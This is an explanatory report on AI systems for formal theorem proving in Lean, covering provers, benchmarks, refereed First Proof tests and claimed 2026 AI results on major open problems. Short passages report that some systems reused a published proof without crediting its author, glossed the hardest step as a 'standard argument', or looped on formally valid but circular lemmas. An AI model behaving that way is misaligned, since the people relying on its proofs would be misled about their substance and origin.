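For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of these variants, including special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them and the original problem, often learning enough from the easier variants to solve the original. At the 2024 IMO, this process took two to three days for each of the three problems AlphaProof solved.

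| Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computing as the second and scores about 15 percentage points higher on each set. The table doesn't show how plain search would have scored with 500 TPU days, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the variants rather than the extra computing.

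### Breaking a theorem into lemmas

A long proof is hard to get right in one piece. If it has ten parts and a model gets each part right half the time, the model will produce a correct proof about once in 1,024 attempts. If Lean can check the parts separately, the model needs about two attempts per part, or 20 in total.

Lean supports this through `sorry`. Here is a plan for proving that n(n + 1) is always even:

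```lean
import Mathlib

lemma even_case (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry

lemma odd_case (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry

theorem even_product (n : ℤ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rcases Int.even_or_odd n with h | h
  · exact even_case n h
  · exact odd_case n h
```

Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the two lemmas and warns that the lemmas still lack proofs. The system can now work on each lemma separately and split it into smaller lemmas if necessary.

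Provers use this idea in different ways. According to Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits theorems recursively to create training examples before any reinforcement learning. Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, writes lemmas before the main proof and reuses the ones that Lean has accepted. In HILBERT, a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plans the proof, and a smaller specialized prover fills in the pieces. On the competition problems it had to split, HILBERT needed an average of 548 calls to the general model and 391 to the prover.

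The split only helps if the lemmas are true and easier than the theorem, and Lean can't check whether they are easier. Kung and colleagues describe a system that unfolded the definitions in a goal to get an intermediate lemma, then folded them back up and proposed the original goal as the next lemma. Every step was formally valid, and the system repeated this circle until its budget ran out. Normally, a language model reviews each split before the system accepts it. On one hard Putnam problem, the system failed in eight runs without this reviewer but needed only two runs with it.

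### Agents that keep a record

Recursive splitting can also waste effort by proving the same lemma in several branches. LEAP, the system that Kung and colleagues built, avoids this by storing all goals and plans in one graph, so every branch can use a lemma once it is proved. To prove a goal, LEAP needs only one plan whose lemmas are all proved. It may also propose lemmas that it doesn't need yet.

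LEAP runs entirely on a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and solved 42 of 60 olympiad-style problems. A version without shared lemmas solved 34. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives a general coding agent access to Lean and library search, solved 20 when the team ran it on the same model. By contrast, ByteDance trained the Seed-Prover 1.5 model itself to use tools, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

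Moalla and colleagues argue that many elaborate workflows are unnecessary, although these results make them look valuable. Their system, h1, has no prescribed plan. The model edits a Lean file, receives the errors after each edit, and can search Mathlib or test fragments. If the validator rejects a submission, a model summarizes what has worked and what has failed, and the proof attempt continues. One accepted proof took 1,123 such rounds.

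h1 has been compared with more structured systems running on the same models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, one long h1 attempt per problem solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans a graph of lemmas and assigns agents to them, solved 597 at $1.47 each, with four attempts and informal proofs as a starting point. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, Numina had used a special team of subagents and a $1,000 budget. h1 with GPT-5.2 solved it for $81.52.

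The comparison comes from h1's own developers and relies partly on estimated costs, but it covers 707 problems, and structured systems solved only two that h1 did not. It is compatible with the LEAP result. Numina runs on Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Moalla and colleagues found that Claude Code also does worse than h1 when both use the same model. LEAP's lead over Numina may therefore be due as much to Numina's weakness as to the value of a lemma graph.

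A simple loop still needs good engineering. AxProverBase, another simple system, rewrites the whole proof after every round of feedback. With the same model and a $20 budget per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Without its search and inspection tools, h1 solved 49, and restoring almost any one of them recovered most of the loss. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) likewise found that memory and library search raise the success rate for the same number of rounds.

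The h1 experiments also compared longer attempts with repeated ones. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to reach the same success rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. A long attempt is therefore a good first choice, but if it gets stuck on a bad idea, starting again is worth the cost.

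### Do specialized provers still win?

In late 2026, general frontier models outperform systems built for formal proof on hard problems if they can work with Lean over many rounds. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model with public weights, scored lower than the frontier models but solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems in h1. The published score for Leanstral 1.5, which Mistral built for Lean, is 34. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, the same number as AlphaProof, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem.

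General models do less well without feedback. *MathAdv* found only modest accuracy for GPT-5.4, and Kung and colleagues cite two benchmarks on which general models often trail specialized ones. But general models seem to learn from errors better than specialized ones do. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 of 30 problems with one attempt and up to 20 corrections, compared with six with 128 fresh attempts. The specialized Goedel-Prover-V2 solved three with fresh attempts and two with corrections. *LAMP* (2026) reports that specialized provers also do worse in unfamiliar areas of mathematics.

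Specialized provers are still useful where cost matters. Leang and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters that beat a prover 167 times its size on competition problems, with 32 attempts each. Specialized provers can also be part of a larger system. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini with AlphaProof, solved one Erdős problem that h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts.

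Calling frontier models "general" is slightly misleading, because they may be trained on a great deal of Lean. AI companies rarely publish how much. Small models trained only to write proofs have become less competitive, but training on Lean may matter as much as ever.

### Where the loop breaks

**Missing definitions.** A prover can't attempt a theorem until it has been stated formally, which is hard when the library lacks the necessary definitions. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, Mathlib was missing so many concepts from olympiad geometry, such as incircles, that many questions were impractical to state. DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to formalize that experts failed to do it on the first day.

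Leang and colleagues trained their models on examples of at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments). If the reasoning and proof together exceeded that limit, they dropped the reasoning, and if the proof alone exceeded it, they dropped the example. Their models therefore never trained on longer proofs. Formal proofs of research results can be far longer. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), the formal version of one paper on an Erdős problem has 8,513 lines and 111 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, a commercial prover, failed on that paper and another after tens of hours.

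A larger context window is only a partial remedy. When h1 summarized its work every ten turns, it solved 72 of 100 Putnam problems, but it solved only 60 when it waited 200 turns, even though the model had more of its earlier work in context. Because h1 also keeps everything in a single file, it can't handle projects the size of Fermat's Last Theorem, which need many files and many agents working in parallel.

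**Large search spaces.** With ten plausible tactics at each state, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps. A good policy greatly reduces how many the system has to try, but it can also keep steering the search in the wrong direction. *ShannonProver* (2026) describes agents writing cryptographic proofs that stick to one approach and work through low-level details when they could have used a general fact already proved. Sometimes the search fails because Lean runs out of time, as happened in all sixteen of h1's failed attempts on that Erdős problem.

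If a formal statement is false because of a mistake, a prover that only looks for proofs will search until its budget runs out. A prover that also looks for disproofs can expose the mistake. In a public collection of open problems, h1 found several faulty statements this way, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

A provable mistranslation is harder to notice because the loop finishes normally. In an example from Lin and colleagues, children share 12 candies and get 4 each, and the question is how many children there are. The formal version required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. If a problem has a single answer, two accepted answers prove that the translation is wrong. Using this test, they found errors in at least 6.1% of the translations by a group of open models and 1.8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates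 are probably higher, since the test misses any bad translation for which the prover doesn't find two answers.

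## Benchmark scores and refereed tests

Most of the success rates quoted so far come from benchmarks, which in this field are fixed sets of formal statements. A system's score is the share of these statements it proves. The kernel checks each proof, so there is little dispute about any single answer. Using a score to compare a system with mathematicians is harder, because the comparison depends on how much effort went into each problem and whether the problem was in the model's training data. Both are often unclear from published scores.

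### miniF2F and the effort behind each score

The longest record is for miniF2F, whose test set contains 244 competition problems. Jiang and colleagues list the published scores with the effort behind each, including these:

| Date | System | Score | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 29.2% | 8 attempts, using tree search |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 attempts, using tree search |
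| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 tree searches with 6,400 model outputs each |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | Repeated refinement, total not disclosed |

Jiang and colleagues copied the percentages from the original papers and did not rerun the systems under common conditions, so the rows don't form a controlled trend. Effort rose along with the scores for the first three years, and the 2024 system could produce 204,800 model outputs for a single problem. Effort also has no common unit, because an attempt can be a search through many proof states or one complete written proof. The systems ran on different versions of Lean and Mathlib, sometimes with different formal statements of the same problem.

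Listing only the high scores makes progress look steadier than it was. ReProver scored 26.5% in June 2023, below the 2021 figure, but it had only one attempt per problem. 3D-Prover scored 53.1% in October 2025, three months after Seed-Prover had solved all but one problem.

More compute can't explain all of the improvement in scores, though. In February 2025 the first Goedel-Prover solved 64.7% of the problems with 25,600 attempts at each. Six months later its successor solved 92.6% with 1,024. The successor was a larger model and probably used more compute per attempt, but such a large gain with 25 times fewer attempts is hard to explain unless the prover itself got better.

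miniF2F is now of little use for measuring progress. Two systems have scored 100%, according to Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. A prover far better than either of them would get the same score.

### PutnamBench and newer tests

Scores on PutnamBench have risen even faster. It contains 672 Lean statements from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 13.0% of them in August 2025, with up to 184 attempts each, and HILBERT reached 70.0% that September. By October 2026, EasyProver, which Ganguly and colleagues built at Amazon around an unmodified Claude model, had proved 669. The top score on the public leaderboard was by then 100% on both tracks, one of which withholds the answer when a problem asks for one.

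Effort per problem is also hard to compare here. EasyProver's score comes from one run rather than 184 attempts, but on the hardest problems that run used more than 300 sub-agents. The number of problems varies slightly too, since some earlier systems were tested on versions with 657 or 660.

A more serious doubt is contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training. Putnam solutions have circulated for decades. Ganguly and colleagues say they can't rule out that their model had read informal solutions to some of the problems, because its training cutoff is not public. The proofs would still be valid, but a model that writes out a remembered solution in Lean is showing skill at formalizing, so its score would exaggerate its ability to find proofs.

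New contests are a better check, and EasyProver also proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam. It proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements its developers had newly generated, but these were about computer programs and had a 30-minute limit each. The lower score may reflect the different subject and the time limit as much as any lack of remembered solutions.

Other benchmarks go beyond competition problems. FormalProofBench covers advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, and MA-ProofBench covers mathematical analysis up to the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing scores on either with scores on miniF2F, since the problems, the rules for interacting with Lean and the budgets all differ. TaoBench restates familiar mathematics with unfamiliar definitions to test whether a prover depends on Mathlib's definitions. MathlibPR tests whether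 a contribution is good enough to merge into Mathlib, which requires more than a proof that Lean accepts.

Some harder problem sets still leave plenty of room for improvement, as LEAP's and AlphaProof's results in the previous section showed. Formal Conjectures, which states research problems in Lean, leaves the most, because many of its problems are open. Contamination is less of a worry with open problems, since there is no published solution to remember. But failures are hard to interpret, because every mathematician who has tried an open problem has failed too, and the formal statement may be wrong. A success is impressive, but the share solved depends mostly on which problems people chose to include.

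### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Unlike these benchmarks, the IMO gives hundreds of people the same test. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six new problems worth seven points each.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. Their conditions were easier than the contestants' because experts first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took days over each problem it solved. The result was good evidence about how well the systems prove statements they are given, but it didn't test whether they could read a problem and formalize it.

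AI systems reached gold level a year later, both with and without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points, the gold-medal threshold that year, by reading the problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language. Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems in Lean, and five complete solutions are worth 35 points.

Ganguly and colleagues list three systems with Lean proofs of all six 2026 IMO problems: their own EasyProver, Axiom Math's AxiomProver, and Humanize, a workflow built for olympiad problems. These are perfect scores, so the IMO can no longer separate the best provers either.

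IMO scores do allow a comparison with humans, but the contestants are school students, and the standard in this report is professional mathematicians. Many professionals would probably score badly at the IMO, because they rarely work against the clock on problems designed to have a short solution. A perfect score places a system above nearly all contestants at contest problems, but it doesn't measure how well the system would prove a lemma from a working mathematician's next paper. An organisation called First Proof set out to test that.

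### First Proof's trial run

To avoid contamination, First Proof uses problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose solutions were still unpublished. The first batch, in February 2026, was an experiment, and *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced it, says it should not be treated as a benchmark yet.

The team posted ten lemmas, encrypted the answers and gave everybody a week. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models had proved two of the ten in the team's own tests, and that outside groups with more elaborate setups proved only one more. OpenAI posted five proofs that appeared correct. Google DeepMind posted six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies at least partially solved up to eight of the problems.

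Nobody could tell how much of the gap came from better unreleased models and how much from human help. Google said its system had no human help, but First Proof had no way to check.

The answers were also hard to mark. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that nearly all of them were in ordinary language and only one had a Lean verification. Three months later, it was still unclear whether some of them were right. Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found the errors hard to spot because nobody who understood the vocabulary would have made them.

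### The second batch

For the second batch, First Proof ran the systems itself and hired referees. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems they had solved with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with AI systems, except under an arrangement in which the provider kept no data.
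2. The authors tried their problems on several strong models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that First Proof selected.
3. First Proof ran four AI systems on its own cloud machines. Each had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.
4. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each answer to two or three of 30 expert referees.
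5. The referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

The line between minor and major revisions affects the results most. First Proof asked referees whether they would trust a competent specialist's fix for the error without checking it. If so, the revision was minor. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least that grade, however poor its writing or citations.

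Between them, the four systems passed seven of the ten problems. The best was ProofCouncil, built by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which calls several public models many times and has them check one another's work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes, while First Proof's later figures imply seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven". ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem. Single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 each and solved four of the nine problems in the developers' comparison.

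The selection of problems biases these scores both downward and upward. Because the problems had already defeated several strong models, the pass rate on ordinary research lemmas is probably higher than six in ten. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, whereas a researcher working on an open question can't be sure that such a proof exists.

The answers varied widely in quality. One system solved a problem about random partial differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. Another problem was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some reused his terms and even his labels without crediting him. The referees also found answers that gave the routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest one only as a "standard argument".

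### The third batch

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems and allowed solutions of up to twelve pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their models. A problem counted as solved if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5.

| System | Developer | Main models | Solved, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
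| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | One call per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Academic and independent developers | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its cost per solved problem was about $210, compared with about $5 for Astra.

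These results are also weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better. A system with a true success rate of 70% on such problems would still solve nine or more out of ten about 15% of the time. Elaborate software around a model can also make it perform worse. MerLean, which also used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, and Jiang and colleagues note that in one case ProofCouncil's revision loop replaced a better argument with a worse one.

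The scoring had changed since June, and referees now marked correctness on a scale from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an openly partial one got zero. The penalty accounts for the hours an expert may need to find the mistake in a plausible proof.

Siege made the most use of the new rule, declining to answer five of the ten problems (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). Declining earns no credit in a count of solved problems, so Siege's score of three out of ten looks worse than it should. But only three of its five submitted answers passed, so its caution doesn't seem to have made them any more reliable than Astra's, though five answers are too few to be sure.

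Referees scored exposition and attribution separately, and the systems did much worse on both. ProofCouncil solved nine problems but got full marks for exposition on only four, and about a third of its answers received a negative average score for it. Astra cited earlier work adequately in four of its ten answers, and ProofCouncil did so in seven. A mathematician using these systems would usually get a correct proof, but would often have to work out what it meant and who deserved credit for the ideas.

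Humanize, in the bottom row, comes from the team whose olympiad workflow proved all six IMO problems in Lean and scored 100% on PutnamBench. The team's First Proof entry solved none of the problems, and every answer contained major errors. The comparison is loose, because the two versions may have run on different models and First Proof did not ask for Lean proofs. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer research ability from a perfect competition score.

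ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. The models probably improved over those four months, but the gain is not a reliable measure of their progress because the problems, the length limit and the marking scheme all changed between the batches. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches.

### Conflicts of interest and the limits of refereeing

First Proof takes money from companies whose systems it tests. Anthropic and OpenAI made unrestricted donations, and Google.org helped to fund the third batch. The organisers say that none of the company donations for the second batch went to the editorial or directors' boards, and problem authors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. Blind refereeing and the public record of answers, referees' reports, costs and logs offer some protection. Jiang and colleagues, whose survey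 is a source for much of this section, disclose that nine of them developed or led one of the systems in the second batch.

All the systems wrote their answers in ordinary language, so a pass means that two or three specialist referees believed the proof, without a check by Lean's kernel. The referees did not always agree. When *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second batch into a test for automatic proof checkers, it kept only the answers on which they agreed.

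First Proof is therefore evidence about proving in general, only indirectly about formal systems. In May 2026 Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that people could formalize "only a handful of problems" and that the rest needed natural language. Formalization has advanced since then, but a prose proof accepted by a referee still has to be formalized and checked in Lean to carry the stronger guarantee. These tests also don't cover the work that comes before a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposals yet for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

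### The missing human score

None of these research tests includes a score for mathematicians. Each First Proof problem was included because its authors had already solved it, so a more useful comparison would be with another specialist who saw the problems for the first time and had the same 24 hours. My guess is that hardly anyone would solve nine, because the problems come from ten fields and few mathematicians could read all of them comfortably. A team with a specialist for each problem would be fairer, but there is no result for one.

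The closest available comparison with humans is the time that the problems' authors say they needed. In the second batch, this ranged from a few hours for a question in combinatorial topology to four or five months for one about lattices. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 hours in total on the nine problems for which First Proof logged its time. When it succeeded, it was usually much faster than the people who first solved the problem, although they also had to come up with the question.

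How long a problem took people to solve was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. The problem about random differential equations took its three authors four to five weeks, and one system solved it using an approach they had not used. Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry took him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it.

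## Open problems and large theorems settled with AI in 2026

First Proof's questions all had short known proofs, but an open problem may need a proof thousands of pages long or may be false as stated. In 2026, AI systems nevertheless settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also formalized two enormous proofs that mathematicians had finished long before.

The table marks each proof as new or already known, to separate evidence about proving theorems from evidence about formalizing existing proofs. The amount of human help also varied, from a single prompt to more than a year of work by specialists.

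| Result | Date in 2026 | Who chose the problem | What people did | Time or compute | Formalized in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (known) | August | An Anthropic researcher | Gave occasional short instructions | 11 days, 6 billion output tokens | Fully |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (new) | 8 September | OpenAI | Set up the run | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Yes, in 17 more hours |
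| October collection (new) | 6 October | OpenAI | Wrote one prompt for most results | — | Less than half of the papers |
| Classification of finite simple groups (known) | By 12 November | Axiom | — | — | Fully |
| Riemann hypothesis (new) | 20 November | Levent Alpöge | Guided the work for months | Six weeks for the decisive part | Fully |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (new) | 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Led the work, with heavy use of AI | More than a year | Yes |
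| Invariant subspace problem (new) | 2 December | — | Confirmed the argument | — | Yes |

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. A public website collects them and labels each one open or solved. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some of them, and few people have seriously tried others, so the list was an obvious place to try AI on many open questions.

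By 30 June 2026, the record of AI contributions listed 57 of these problems as solved by AI alone and 116 as solved by AI together with people. "Alone" refers to how the argument was found; people still chose the list and started the runs. According to Lean's timeline of milestones, Google DeepMind announced in May that AlphaProof Nexus had autonomously produced proofs of nine Erdős problems.

An "open" label means only that the people who maintain the list don't know of a solution. A separate study went through 700 problems with that label and addressed 13 of them. Five of the solutions were new, and the other eight involved results already in the literature. Jiang and colleagues cite the study for distinguishing these two kinds of contribution. Finding a forgotten paper is useful and often hard for a human, but it is little evidence that a system can prove things.

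The 57 and the five are compatible because the study counted one project's successes on a fixed set of problems, while the public record includes everyone's successes but omits their failures.

### Navier–Stokes, with a force and without

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is whether motion that starts out smooth in three dimensions stays smooth forever or can break down after a finite time. Under the official statement, a solution can be either a proof that the motion always stays smooth when there is no force, or an example in which a smooth start and a smooth force lead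 to a breakdown.

OpenAI announced an example of the second kind on 8 September 2026. About 10,000 agents searched for the proof for 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). The Lean version took another 17 hours, whereas Hales's team needed eleven years to formalize the Kepler proof. Critics dispute whether the Lean version follows the written argument.

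It is harder to say how much of the idea came from the model. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described his own progress with Levent Alpöge hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work followed a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread, summarizes Buckmaster's statement that he and Alpöge had spent a year on the problem with the help of Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that he was concerned OpenAI might have trained on their Codex sessions.

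That concern is unconfirmed and does not affect the proof's validity, but it affects what the case is evidence for. A model that found the route through a smooth force by itself did more than one that had seen it in its training data, and 88 hours is a fair measure of the work only if the model found the route itself.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a breakdown with no force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. Zero is a smooth force, so an example without a force also settles the version of the problem that allows one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

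Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy, which specialists had considered promising before:

1. Use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, so that it breaks down in finite time.
2. Bound the error of the approximation rigorously.
3. Use perturbation theory, the study of how solutions respond to small changes, to turn the approximate solution into an exact one.

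The same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a breakdown proof for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. They used AI heavily for this too. Both proofs have Lean versions.

Two efforts found a breakdown in the same equations. OpenAI's used a huge number of agents over four days, while the other took two specialists with AI tools more than a year. The specialists reached a stronger result, but the comparison isn't fair because by then they could also read OpenAI's.

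### OpenAI's October collection

On 6 October, OpenAI published about 720 papers containing some 370 families of related results. The papers came from about 4,000 problems that the company had posed to its models. Quanta counted 377 results and reported that most came from a single prompt, according to a summary in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Some of these results would have made a mathematician's career. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction can't have a lower dimension than the space around it. Hong Wang received a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving the three-dimensional case with Joshua Zahl. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's release included proofs in two more settings, and one of the papers, going by its title, proves the four-dimensional case. According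 to TechSpot, another result, on the distribution of primes, would have merited a Fields Medal if a person had found it.

Even a single-prompt result depends on some human work. People chose the 4,000 questions, and a specialist had already judged each question from the research literature to be precise, open and worth answering. The model does everything after that, including choosing the method. Such results are about the clearest evidence that open problems can provide of a model's ability to prove given statements.

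The collection is only partly formal. As of 12 November, Xena counted 722 papers and said around 45% had some Lean code. The same post also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which would be 40% of the papers. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves roughly 250 main theorems with a formal proof, or about a third of the number of papers.

One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but the Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed it proved more. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished.

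OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 papers by the same date because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three withdrawals is a very low error rate, but it is a minimum, because specialists can't have read all the papers closely in five weeks, and errors in the less interesting ones may take years to find.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a failed attempt in August

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

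ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

extended to complex numbers s. It says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how regularly the primes are spread out. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimate is wrong by at most a constant times

x^θ · log x.

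Under the hypothesis, θ can be 1/2, so for x = 10^20 the factor x^θ is only 10^10. Before 2026 nobody had proved that θ can be below 1 at all. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the subject of the October result on primes, is that some value below 1 works. TechSpot reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called that result the biggest advance in the area in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

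Anthropic had already set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the full hypothesis in the summer. The attempt, which became public in August, failed. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude ran about 60 subagents and tried about 650 ideas that didn't work, and the human input was mostly encouragement. As a by-product, Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, worked out how this related to earlier research, and Claude and another employee formalized the result in Lean.

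### Alpöge's work with Claude

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof, found with Claude, of both the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version covering a larger family of functions. He had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student and knew a great deal about the surrounding mathematics.

His account starts from an older success. Mathematicians had long since proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which curves over finite number systems take the place of the whole numbers. One proof, due to Sergei Stepanov, works by counting points:

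1. To show that a curve has few points, construct a nonzero polynomial of some degree D that vanishes at every one of them.
2. Make it vanish to a high order m at each point, which means that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity. With N points, N · m can't exceed D, so N is at most D/m.

If the degree D is 1,000, the method allows up to 1,000 points when m is 1, but only 100 when m is 10. The method depends on getting a high m without raising D much. That requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

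*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the letter in which Alpöge announced the proof. According to the letter, he first saw how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift stands in for one more order of vanishing. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, so a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

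From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He also says he has little mastery of the advanced theory of symmetric functions that the later steps rely on. By his account, the human contribution was largest at the beginning, in choosing the problem and the analogy, and the model did most of the technical work.

The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with one of the results OpenAI published that day, so the proof also built on a competitor's work. According to Torres's summary, Quanta described months of repeated, expert-guided work. The two accounts are consistent if those months include Alpöge's earlier projects with Claude, which the letter also mentions.

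Alpöge is the only witness to all this, which is a reason for caution. He works for Anthropic, and Claude compiled the timeline for him. He has been open about how much he didn't follow at the time, but nobody else can yet say which ideas came from whom.

Claude failed in August with encouragement and succeeded in November with an expert's guidance. The guidance could have made the difference, but so could OpenAI's October results, which were available for the second attempt, or a newer model, if one was used.

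### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it unfit to publish. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the formal proof the day after its release.

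On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The first proof was therefore more than 200 times as long as necessary. One would expect some of that excess from a system that stops as soon as the checker accepts its work.

### Two counterexamples

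A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all objects of some kind. In 2026, Anthropic's models found counterexamples to two conjectures that had been open for decades.

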